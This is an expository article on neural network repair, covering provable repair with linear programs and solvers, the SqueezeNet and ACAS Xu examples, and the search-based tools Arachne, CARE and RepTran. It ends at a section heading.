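# Neural network repair in software engineering and formal verification

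## What it means to repair a trained network

Neural network repair corrects known errors in a trained network by changing its weights, the numbers learned in training, as little as possible. The repaired network must give acceptable outputs on the inputs known to cause errors and should otherwise behave as before. Software engineers and researchers in formal verification (proving programs correct) began working on the problem around 2019, and many of their methods guarantee that the repaired network meets a written specification. Over the same years, machine-learning researchers have worked on a related task, using tools called knowledge editors to change single facts in a language model.

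SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, makes the kind of error that repair is meant to correct. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) restricted it to nine classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. The restricted network was 93.6% accurate on ImageNet's validation images but 18.6% accurate on 752 harder photographs of the same classes. It labelled one fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence.

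Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected the harder photographs for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They took unmodified pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and kept only those that ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, got wrong, including 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. SqueezeNet's 18.6% accuracy on this set therefore doesn't estimate its accuracy in everyday use. But the researchers estimated that people classify about 90% of the pictures correctly, and an owner whose classifier failed on them would want it fixed.

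### The case against retraining

The network can be retrained with the failed images added to its training data, but Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that this takes days or weeks for SqueezeNet on modern hardware. Retraining also requires the original training data, which may contain private medical records, belong to someone else, or be lost. It can change the network's behaviour on any input, so it may introduce errors on inputs the network previously handled correctly.

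Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining from scratch because it continues from the existing weights and uses only a small set of data collected after the failures came to light. It does not need the original data, but the network is more likely to lose what it learned from that data. Both remedies also depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If a run fails, nobody knows whether the task was impossible or the settings were bad, because gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction used in nearly all training) cannot prove that no better solution exists.

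A cruder fix leaves the weights unchanged and adds a lookup table that replaces the network's output on inputs it is known to get wrong. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues reject this fix in *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) because a photograph of the same object from another angle would not match any entry in the table.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on five image datasets. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model corrected the most errors on held-out test images, 14.82% on average, compared with 7.32% for methods that adjust selected neurons and 5.99% for the two that work on layers. The whole-model methods also introduced the most errors, turning 1.94% of test images from right to wrong, compared with 1.72% for the neuron methods and 0.94% for the layer methods. Some whole-model methods were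 very slow. One took 78 hours on a small digit classifier, while a layer method took 13 seconds.

That comparison tested the methods on different images from the ones they were given to repair, so it did not measure whether a method made the corrections it guaranteed. The case against retraining therefore rests on the resources it requires, its side effects and the absence of any proof, not on retraining correcting too few errors.

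### Networks made of linear pieces

Most provable repair methods exploit the structure of layered ReLU networks, a common type of network. Such a network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector v by a weight matrix W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every component, so its output is ReLU(Wv + b). The last layer usually omits the ReLU. A unit is on when the input to its ReLU is positive, and off, with output zero, when that input is negative.

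An example that Sotoudeh and Thakur use is small enough to compute by hand. For inputs x between 0 and 2, their network works out as

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, and N(x) = −x. Between 1 and 2 both are on, and N(x) = −x + (x − 1) = −1. An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on for that input. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, so called because the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant on it. Here the linear regions are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. A large network has far more of them, in many dimensions, but each still has flat faces.

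Changing one weight so that the second unit computes ReLU(2x − 1) makes the unit switch on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, which moves the border between the regions. Beyond the new border, the formula becomes N(x) = x − 1, so the output at x = 1.5 changes from −1 to 0.5. The output at x = 0.25 stays the same.

This double effect is the main technical obstacle to repair. If w is the changed weight, the output at x = 0.75 stays at −0.75 as w grows from 1 to 4/3, where the second unit switches on, and then rises linearly to −0.25 at w = 2. So even for one fixed input, the output is not a linear function of the weight. In a network with hundreds of units, a change in an early layer can switch many other units on or off.

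### Writing down what the network should do

A specification is a set of inputs together with the outputs allowed on them. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the task as taking a faulty network f and finding a network f̃ such that f̃(x) lies in the allowed output set for every x in the input set. The allowed outputs are usually those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

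If the input set is a finite list, the task is point repair. For the small network above, Sotoudeh and Thakur require the output at 0.5 to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at 1.5 to lie between −0.2 and 0. The existing outputs are −0.5 and −1, so both need correcting. If the input set is continuous, the task is region repair. For example, the output might be required to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Regions are often boxes, with a lower and an upper limit on each input, or more generally polytopes, which are shapes bounded by flat faces.

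Classification fits the same form. A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the highest, so the requirement "class i wins on input x" means

N(x)ᵢ − N(x)ⱼ ≥ 0 for every other class j.

With nine classes, there are eight inequalities per photograph, or 6,016 for all 752 photographs. Replacing the zero with a small positive number rules out ties. Each inequality is linear in the network's outputs. But a repair changes the weights, and the inequality may not be linear in those, as in the example with w.

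### Solvers

Provable repair relies mainly on three kinds of general-purpose software. One is the solver for linear programs, which are problems of finding the vector z that minimises a linear quantity c·z subject to linear constraints Az ≤ b. Algorithms solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and commercial solvers handle very large ones. In repair, the unknowns are the changes δ₁, δ₂, … to the weights. To keep the largest change small, one adds an unknown t, requires −t ≤ δₖ ≤ t for every weight, and minimises t.

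A quadratic program keeps the linear constraints but minimises a quadratic quantity, such as the sum of the squared changes. It can also be solved in polynomial time if that quantity is convex (bowl-shaped), as a sum of squares is. *WARP* (2026) formulates the repair of transformers, the networks behind language models, as a quadratic program for finding the smallest change to one layer that corrects the predictions on the faulty inputs and preserves those on a second set.

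SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers determine whether any values satisfy a logical formula that contains arithmetic. They can express "this unit is on or off", which a linear program cannot, but they have to search through cases, and n ReLU units can produce up to 2ⁿ of them. Much of the work on provable repair tries to avoid that search. Sotoudeh and Thakur, for instance, use a "decoupled" network, in which one set of weights determines which units are on and a separate set computes the values. The repair changes only the second set.

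### Measuring success, and the trouble with "small"

Efficacy is the share of the specified inputs that the repaired network handles correctly. Generalisation is the improvement on similar inputs outside the specification, such as other foggy pictures when the repair used a few foggy pictures. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs. For SqueezeNet, Sotoudeh and Thakur measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary ImageNet photographs. They could not measure generalisation, because the hard photographs share no feature that a repair could generalise from.

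Drawdown compares two accuracies, so it can miss new errors when they are offset by new correct answers. In the comparison by You and colleagues, the training method of Sinitsin and colleagues changed the network's answers from right to wrong on 12.45% of the test images in one dataset. Accuracy fell only from 65.54% to 65.48%, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right. Someone who had learned to rely on the old model's answers would find the new network very different.

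Most repair methods try to limit side effects on other inputs by keeping the change in weights small. They usually measure this change by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm) or the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm). This is reasonable, but a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour, which is what the user cares about. Sinitsin and colleagues forced an image classifier to give a chosen, usually wrong, label to one image at a time. With plain gradient descent on all the weights, each edit shifted the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Restricting the edit to an early group of layers changed fewer weights but shifted the error rate by an average of 18.3 points.

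In a more extreme case, involving language models, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero certain individual weights that earlier work had singled out. They report in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* that perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters. The edit changed few weights, but it changed each by a large amount because these weights are unusually large. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only for their magnitude had no measurable effect, so not every large weight matters this much. A bound on the change in weights therefore does not bound the change in behaviour, and drawdown still has to be measured.

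### Three different promises

"Provable" can refer to different guarantees. The weakest is that the repaired network is correct on every input in a given list. Anyone can check this by running the network on the list, and a fine-tuned network that passes is as correct on those inputs as one produced by a solver. The proof adds a guarantee, before the method is run, that it will never return a network that fails this check.

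Running a network cannot show that a repair is the smallest possible, or that no repair exists, because both claims also concern repairs that nobody tried. A linear-programming solver can prove both. When Sotoudeh and Thakur required SqueezeNet to classify all 752 photographs correctly, their method found repairs in seven of the ten repairable layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that no repair existed in the remaining two. These proofs cover only changes to a single layer of a decoupled network, so they do not rule out a repair that changes several layers.

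A third guarantee is correctness on every input in a region, which no finite set of test runs can establish. For example, the small network's output might be required to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. Tests at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 all pass, yet the network violates the requirement at every point beyond 0.8. More tests would catch this fault, but with five inputs, or 784, the region where a network violates its requirement can be so small that millions of random tests miss it.

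### ACAS Xu, the standard test

Researchers have tested this third promise most thoroughly in aircraft collision avoidance. The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these prototype networks as a test case for verification.

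Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so the inequalities that specify a chosen advisory are the reverse of those for an image classifier, which chooses the highest score. Every network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the one they repaired has 13,350 parameters.

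Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this cannot rule out faults between the simulated points, so they set out to prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of inputs. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. On eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each, two well-known SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two apiece. Reluplex, which extends a standard linear-programming algorithm to handle ReLU units directly, solved all eight in at most 93 seconds.

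One of the ten safety properties in Katz and colleagues' study concerns an intruder at a large vertical separation when the previous advisory was "weak left". The network should then advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The property covers a five-dimensional box of inputs, with the intruder up to 60,760 feet away and both aircraft flying at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an input in that box for which the network gives neither advisory. Katz and colleagues envisioned fixing this by retraining the network.

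The same property is awkward for repair because "either of two advisories" is a choice between two lists of inequalities, and a linear program can encode only one. ACAS Xu is still a standard test, though. Ma and colleagues, for example, evaluated their 2025 method on 36 cases in which a network violated a safety property.

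## Locating faulty weights and searching for better ones, 2019 to 2026

Software engineers who began repairing neural networks around 2019 already had a routine for fixing programs automatically. It starts with failing tests, which expose the fault, and passing tests, which record behaviour that the fix must preserve. A tool ranks pieces of code by suspicion, placing code run mostly by failing tests above code that passing tests also run. It then edits the suspicious code, reruns the tests and keeps the edits that do best.

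*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) applied this routine to image classifiers with a tool called Arachne. Misclassified images replace the failing tests, correctly classified images replace the passing ones, and weights replace the code. A patch is a list of new values for a few weights. Networks are easier to work on than programs in one respect, because the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) can show progress before any answer changes. Almost any change to a weight shifts the loss, whereas an edit to a program either changes a test's outcome or doesn't.

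In another respect, neural networks are harder to repair than programs. A bug in a program is a mistake somebody made in a particular place, whereas any trained model is expected to misclassify some inputs. Sohn and colleagues leave open whether a network that does so contains a "fault" at all. Fault localisation here means ranking weights or neurons by how much they appear to contribute to an error, with no known right answer to check the ranking against. The term also has an unrelated use. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compares tools that look for mistakes in the training set-up, such as a wrong learning rate, and leave individual weights to training.

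### How Arachne chooses the weights

Even a simple network has thousands of weights, too many to search at once. The 2019 version of Arachne considers only the weights leading into the last layer, on the reasoning that changes nearer the input would affect more of the network's behaviour. It gives each weight two scores. The gradient of the loss on the misclassified images, ∂L/∂w, measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. The forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it comes from, measures how much the weight contributes to the current output.

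The two scores often rank weights differently, so Arachne keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of weights that no other weight beats on both scores. If weight A has a gradient score of 0.9 and an impact score of 0.2, B has 0.5 and 0.5, and C has 0.4 and 0.4, then A and B stay and C drops out because B beats it on both. In the 2019 experiments, about five weights remained on average.

The later journal version, *Arachne* (2022), covers every layer and brings the correctly classified images into the ranking. It computes each score once on the misclassified images and once on an equally large sample of correct ones, and combines them as

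score = (score on misclassified images) / (1 + score on correct images).

A weight that matters to everything therefore ranks below a weight that matters mainly to the errors. Forward impact also needs a new formula, because a weight may now be several layers away from the output. For the weight wᵢⱼ from neuron i to neuron j, it is

(oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂o′ⱼ,

where the o's are the activations of the neurons feeding neuron j, o′ⱼ is neuron j's own activation and O is the network's output. The fraction is the share of neuron j's input that arrives through this weight, and the derivative is neuron j's influence on the output.

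To test the ranking, Sohn and colleagues added noise to one weight until at least 0.1% of the test predictions changed, then checked how high that weight ranked. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Arachne scored 0.9945 on a clothing classifier, compared with 0.9237 for the gradient alone. On two other classifiers, the gradient alone did as well or almost as well.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers damaged only weights with above-average gradients, which favours any ranking that uses gradients. The clothing classifier has about 79,000 weights, so a score of 0.9945 still places roughly 400 of them above the damaged one, while a patch for that network changes about eight weights. The researchers also acknowledge that errors that arise in training probably come from many weights acting together.

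### Searching for a patch

Once Arachne has chosen, say, ten weights, a patch is a vector of ten numbers, and the task is to find a good point in a ten-dimensional space. The 2019 version uses particle swarm optimisation. A hundred candidate patches, the particles, move through the space, and each has a position x and a velocity v. At every step

v ← χ(v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)) and x ← x + v,

where p is the best position this particle has visited, g is the best that any particle has visited, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers and χ is a constant that keeps the swarm from flying apart. Each particle thus drifts towards both its own best patch and the swarm's.

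The journal version replaces the swarm with differential evolution, which breeds new patches from old ones. For each patch X in a population of 100, it picks three others at random and forms a trial patch

V = X₁ + F(X₂ − X₃),

with F drawn between 0.5 and 1. Each number in the trial patch has roughly a 70% chance of coming from this formula and otherwise keeps its old value. V replaces X if it is at least as good, so the population never gets worse. Both versions run for at most 100 rounds and stop early after ten rounds without improvement.

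What counts as good depends on the fitness function. In the journal version, a correctly classified image scores 1 and a misclassified one scores 1/(1 + loss). The fitness of a patch is

(sum of scores on the originally correct images) + α × (sum of scores on the originally misclassified images).

The usual setting is α = 10. An error with a loss of 3 scores 0.25, so correcting it adds 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 to the fitness, while breaking a correct image lowers it by less than 1. A patch that corrects this error and breaks seven correct images therefore scores higher than no patch. The 2019 formula had the opposite bias. With one misclassified image and 200 correct ones, the error could contribute at most 2 to the fitness, and the correct images up to 201.

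Arachne changes only a few weights, but neither formula penalises large changes to them. Both versions also draw their starting values at random from the distribution of weights in the layer, instead of using the trained values.

### What Arachne fixed and what it broke

The 2019 experiments used Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). Sohn and colleagues stopped training early, at about 85% to 87% accuracy, to obtain plenty of errors. They then used Arachne to try to correct one misclassified image at a time, in 30 runs per network. It succeeded in 20% of the runs on Fashion-MNIST, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on GTSRB. When they chose the weights at random, the search never succeeded. This is better evidence for localisation than the tests with planted faults.

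They also used Arachne to target each network's most common misclassification. For CIFAR-10 this was cats labelled as dogs, and Arachne reduced these errors by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on test images. For comparison, they retrained each network for a few rounds on the same small set of images Arachne used. The table gives the average effect on 10,000 test images.

| | Fixed by Arachne | Broken by Arachne | Fixed by retraining | Broken by retraining |
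|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 106 | 98 | 549 | 452 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 67 | 89 | 141 | 122 |

Arachne was designed to disturb few of a network's answers, and it disturbed far fewer than retraining did. But its net gain on CIFAR-10 was eight correctly classified images, against 97 for retraining, and on Fashion-MNIST it broke more answers than it fixed. The CIFAR-10 patch mostly moved the border between cats and dogs. About 90 of the images it fixed were cats, and 51 of the images it broke were dogs.

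The journal version reports similar results with fully trained networks and more aggressive settings. On CIFAR-10, the patches corrected 83% of the cats mistaken for dogs in the images used for repair and 71% in held-out images, so the corrections generalise. However, accuracy on dogs fell as accuracy on cats rose. With α = 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α = 1, the rise was 5.7 points and the fall 3.8.

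Arachne did worse when Sohn and colleagues gave it a random tenth of all errors instead of errors of a single type. It corrected 10.8% of them on CIFAR-10, 8.7% on clothing images and 13.0% on traffic signs. The share of previously correct CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified after repair is 0.3% in the paper's text but 3.1% in its results table, and only the higher figure fits the reported net loss of about 14 correct images. The clothing network had a net loss of about 17 correct images, and the traffic-sign network had a net gain of about eight.

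The researchers also compared Arachne with Apricot, an earlier tool that trains several copies of a network on parts of the data and uses them to decide in which direction to adjust the original's weights. Across five classifiers and three types of misclassification in each, Arachne removed 61.3% of the targeted errors in unseen images, compared with 10.2% for Apricot. Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes, and Apricot took 1.5 to 9.5 hours. The comparison favored Arachne because Apricot aims to improve overall accuracy and the researchers had shortened Apricot's training to save time. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, Apricot raised test accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, while Arachne lowered it to 74.4%.

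Such a trade might be worthwhile for a classifier that predicts gender from a face, for example. Only 22% of the faces in one such classifier's data were women's, and it misclassified 13.2% of women and 2.7% of men. Arachne reduced the error on women to 11.5% but raised the error on men to 5.6%. The gap narrowed mainly because the network got worse at recognising men, and total errors probably rose because most of the faces were men's.

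Sohn and colleagues describe Arachne as a "hot-patch" to use until developers can retrain the model properly, and they say it shifts the network's priorities without teaching it anything. Their results support this description. In one experiment, they simulated repeated use by repairing 20 new errors one after another in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network. Fifteen repairs succeeded, and accuracy on unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70%.

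### Independent tests of Arachne

Another group, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, reran the journal version of Arachne on the same three datasets in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*. They patched the three most frequent confusions in each network and looked at which answers changed. Arachne seldom corrected errors made with high confidence, and most of the correct answers it broke had been given with low confidence. Both findings would be expected if a patch moves a border between classes, because only images near the border, where confidence is low, would change class.

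Ishimoto and colleagues used only the original network's confidence to predict which correctly classified images would break, scoring 0.931 on the same scale as the planted-fault test. Their predictions of which errors Arachne would fix scored lower, at 0.768. Before running a repair, an owner could therefore estimate its damage more reliably than its benefit. To build the predictors, they cut the larger group in each comparison to the size of the smaller, which left 402 repaired images and 580 broken ones. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the nine patches broke more images than they fixed.

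Arachne was also one of the eight neuron-level methods in the comparison by You and colleagues, who found that all kinds of repair became less effective as the models grew. None of the 16 methods repaired models best while preserving fairness, backward compatibility and robustness to small disturbances in the input. You and colleagues also cite interviews in which practitioners said they don't use such tools because researchers test them under inconsistent conditions and the repairs may damage properties that nobody measured.

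### CARE and the effect of each neuron

Arachne's gradient score describes what happens when a weight moves very slightly. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, argue that this is a poor guide to which parts of a network cause an error. Their tool, CARE, scores whole neurons by intervening on them. It fixes a neuron's output at a value β, runs many sampled inputs through the network and averages the amount of bad behaviour y that results. In the notation of causal inference this is

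E[y | do(x = β)],

where x is the neuron's output and "do" means that somebody sets the value instead of merely observing it.

The definition of y depends on the goal. For fairness, it is the difference between the network's scores for two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. For a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer, it is the score of that answer. CARE selects the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights by particle swarm, minimising

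(1 − α) × (rate of bad behaviour) + α × (1 − accuracy).

One network repaired with CARE has 139 neurons and predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Before the repair, its rate of favourable predictions differed by 1.3 percentage points between men and women. CARE took two minutes to score the neurons, then changed the weights of 13 and cut the difference to 0.7 points. Accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

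In six such tests on three small networks, CARE reduced unfairness by 61.9% on average. In three image classifiers with planted backdoors, it cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to about 1% or less and left accuracy almost unchanged. On two image classifiers, it reduced backdoor attacks by 99.9%, compared with 19.3% for NNrepair, which uses a constraint solver.

Sun and colleagues then repeated the repairs with the same number of neurons chosen by gradient or at random. On the backdoors, the causal choice reduced attacks by 99.5% on average, the gradient choice by 27% and the random choice by 6%. In the fairness repairs, the gradient and random choices both reduced unfairness by about 74%, more than CARE did, but they lowered accuracy by roughly 18 and 12 percentage points respectively, compared with less than 2 for CARE. The researchers had selected the values of α for the comparison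 by looking at CARE's results, which may have put the other choices at a disadvantage.

The experiments support scoring neurons by intervention, at least for backdoors. Sun and colleagues' explanation is more doubtful, because they describe gradients as mere statistical correlations. A later overview, *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), makes the same criticism of conventional repair in general. But gradients are causal too, since a gradient is the exact rate at which the output responds to a tiny intervention on a neuron. CARE makes much larger interventions, which can reveal effects that a local slope misses.

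### RepTran and transformers

These tools dealt with small, mostly older kinds of network. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, adapted Arachne to the transformer, whose layers alternate between attention, which mixes information from different parts of the input, and a feed-forward network, which processes each part separately. The feed-forward network computes

W₂ σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂,

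where z is its input and σ is an activation function. Earlier research on language models had found that the neurons between W₁ and W₂ store learned associations, so RepTran looks for faults there.

RepTran multiplies Arachne's two scores for each weight by a score for the neuron the weight connects to. The neuron score is high when the neuron is strongly active on the misclassified images and its activity varies differently on those images than on correctly classified ones. RepTran then selects the 472 highest-ranked weights, 0.01% of those in the last feed-forward network, and uses differential evolution to search for new values.

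The researchers tested RepTran on a vision transformer, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They built nine fault benchmarks for each dataset. Each benchmark is a set of errors of one type: one class mistaken for another, images wrongly assigned to a given class, or images of a given class assigned to other classes. On unseen images, RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on average. Arachne, applied to the same layer, corrected 17.1%, and changing 472 randomly chosen weights corrected 8.3%. RepTran caused the network to misclassify 1.5% of the images it had previously classified correctly, compared with 0.2% for Arachne. Each repair took about eight minutes with RepTran and ten with Arachne.

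The repair rate is a percentage of a few targeted errors, while the break rate is a percentage of all the images the model had classified correctly, so a break rate of 1.5% can mean many more new errors than repairs. In its best case, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors in the CIFAR-100 test images and broke 0.9% of the correct ones, or about 80 images. In its worst case for side effects, it corrected about 12 of 13 errors and broke 5.7%, or nearly 500 images. Ishimoto and colleagues call the trade-off reasonable. It could be if the targeted error is dangerous and the new ones are harmless, but the method does not ensure that they are harmless.

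The fitness function helps explain the damage. It averages the scores within each group of images before adding them, so with 30 errors and 9,000 correct images, fixing one error can outweigh getting a hundred or more of the correct images wrong, even at α = 1. This may also be why varying α from 1 to 10 made no significant difference here, although it had mattered a lot for Arachne.

Most of RepTran's lead over Arachne also comes from selecting more weights rather than from the neuron score. Arachne's Pareto front had selected only 11 weights on average. When the researchers averaged Arachne's two scores so that it could select as many weights as RepTran, the difference in repair rate was statistically significant in only one of eight comparisons, the one with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. With 944 weights, Arachne did slightly better on a combined measure of repairs and breaks. The neuron score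 seems to help when only a few weights can be changed, and otherwise the number of weights matters more than the formula for choosing them.

### Repair without a proof

The main objection to all three tools is that their search offers no guarantees. The result depends on the input images and on random numbers, and the search may stop at a poor patch after ten rounds without improvement. When Arachne failed on five of the 20 successive errors, it was unclear whether a repair existed, which a solver can sometimes determine.

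Repair by search comes with no proof that the patched network is correct on the listed inputs. Running the network on those inputs would be enough if it got them all right, but it usually gets some wrong. Arachne, for example, left 17% of the cats labelled as dogs in the images used for the repair. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with PRoViT, a provable method for vision transformers. A version of PRoViT that combines brief fine-tuning with a linear program corrected 5% more errors than RepTran on unseen images and introduced 20% fewer new ones, though it took 51% longer. Another version, which uses only the linear program, ran out of time on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet benchmarks. A method can therefore provide a proof without repairing less well, but its solver can be slow.

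A better argument for search is that it applies to many kinds of network and many goals. It only needs to run the network and measure the result, so it doesn't require ReLU units or any other particular structure. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne on an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, and reduced the number of negative tweets about airlines that it classed as neutral. The goal can be anything measurable, including statistics over a whole population, such as the difference in favourable predictions between men and women. The usual inequalities on single outputs do not express such statistics. Later tools such as STAR and ASTRA, which repair language models, also do without proofs.

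The ACAS Xu results show that CARE can handle a wide range of properties but doesn't guarantee that the repaired network satisfies them. CARE can work with the "weak left" property, which is hard to handle with a linear program, because it only has to count violations. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 inputs on which one of the networks violated the property, and the repaired network still violated it on 0.65% of them, or about 65. On another network and property, the repair removed every sampled violation, but other inputs in the region could still violate the property.

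## The smallest change as a problem for a solver, 2020 to 2021

Unlike a search, a solver can prove that no repair exists, but only for a task that someone has stated exactly. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, write θ for the trained network's weights, S for the finite set of inputs it misclassifies and F(x) for the correct class of input x. The task is to find the change δ that

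minimises ‖δ‖ subject to argmax N(x; θ + δ) = F(x) for every x in S.

Here N(x; θ + δ) is the output of the network with changed weights, argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, usually in the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm.

### Why one layer is easier than several

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, had already solved a restricted version of this problem, in which only one layer may change. Their example is a network with two hidden units and two output scores:

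h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = h₂ − h₁.

For the input (3, 4), the hidden values are 0 and 2 and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network chooses class 2. Suppose class 1 is correct. If all eight weights may change, by amounts w₁ to w₈, the first score contains terms such as

(1 + w₅) · ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)).

The unknowns multiply one another, and some of them sit inside a ReLU. A linear program allows neither.

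Changing only the last layer removes both obstacles. The hidden values stay at 0 and 2 when the output weights change. If a and b are the changes to the two weights leaving h₂, the scores become 2(−1 + a) and 2(1 + b), and class 1 scores at least as high as the other class when a − b ≥ 2. This inequality is linear, so a linear program can find the smallest repair in the ℓ∞ norm, which is a = 1 and b = −1.

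The repair is small, but it prevents class 2 from scoring higher than class 1 on any input. It sets both of h₂'s outgoing weights to zero, which leaves y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = −h₁, and h₁ is never negative.

Changing the first layer does less damage here. For the input (3, 4), the hidden values become ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2), and class 1 ties or beats class 2 when the first value is at least as large as the second. Each hidden unit may end up on or off, so finding the smallest change means going through four cases, each of which is a linear program. Switching the second unit off takes a change of 2/7, about 0.29, to each of two weights, while switching the first unit on takes at least 5/7. The best first-layer repair is therefore less than a third the size of the best last-layer repair, and class 2 still wins on other inputs, such as (1, 0).

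### How Marabou searches the cases

Goldberger and colleagues use Marabou, a verification program that succeeded Reluplex, for that search. Verifiers normally take a fixed network and look for an input that produces an unwanted output. In repair, the inputs are fixed and the weights are unknown, so the researchers build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes. Its first-layer weights are the values that enter the changed layer, which are constant for a given input. A repair of size at most δ exists exactly when the new network has an input, with every component between −δ and δ, that produces the desired output. A binary search over δ then finds the smallest repair to within a small tolerance.

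*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes how Marabou answers such a question. Marabou first solves the linear part with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, and checks whether the solution satisfies the ReLU constraints. If it doesn't, Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the question into one case with the unit on and one with it off, and repeats the process on each. This produces a tree of cases, and if every branch ends in a contradiction, no repair of that size exists.

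The tree grows quickly because a unit can be on for one input and off for another, so each input to be corrected needs its own copy of the network. Correcting 100 inputs through the first layer of a network with 150 hidden units involves 15,000 choices of on or off. Goldberger and colleagues changed only the last layer in their experiments, so the results don't show how well Marabou repairs earlier layers. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that a different kind of solver took six hours to fully repair one hidden layer in a network with 64 hidden nodes, which suggests how slow repairing earlier layers can be.

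### Removing watermarks

The main experiment used watermarks, secret inputs that a network's owner trains it to label in unexpected ways so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. Goldberger and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 watermarks, then looked for the smallest change to its 1,500 output weights that would remove some of them. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary digits after these changes.

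| Watermarks removed | Smallest ℓ∞ change | Smallest ℓ₁ change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | not attempted |

Changing the network's answer on a single picture lowered accuracy by ten percentage points under the ℓ∞ norm, which lets nearly every weight change slightly. The ℓ₁ norm, which favours large changes to very few weights, lowered accuracy less on average, but in the worst case removing one watermark left the network 56% accurate. Removing some watermarks also affected others. In one run, removing five erased 80 of the 100, with little loss of accuracy.

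Watermarks are a severe test because the owner trained the network to retain them. Refaeli and Katz later corrected ordinary misclassified digits by changing the last layer of a different network. The largest weight change in each repair averaged 0.03, compared with 0.34 for a watermark. Even so, the worst of those 2,000 repairs, each meant to correct one digit, left the network 58.5% accurate.

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) objects to the smallest-change formulation on these grounds and proposes minimising the original training loss instead, with the corrections as constraints. This targets what the user cares about but, unlike minimising the change, requires data that represent the network's normal inputs.

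Goldberger and colleagues stopped at five watermarks under the ℓ₁ norm because Marabou became too slow. A linear program can handle the absolute values in that norm by giving each weight's change its own bound and minimising the sum of the bounds. Goldberger and colleagues believed this was impossible, but Sotoudeh and Thakur used an encoding of this kind a year later.

### Three points on ACAS Xu

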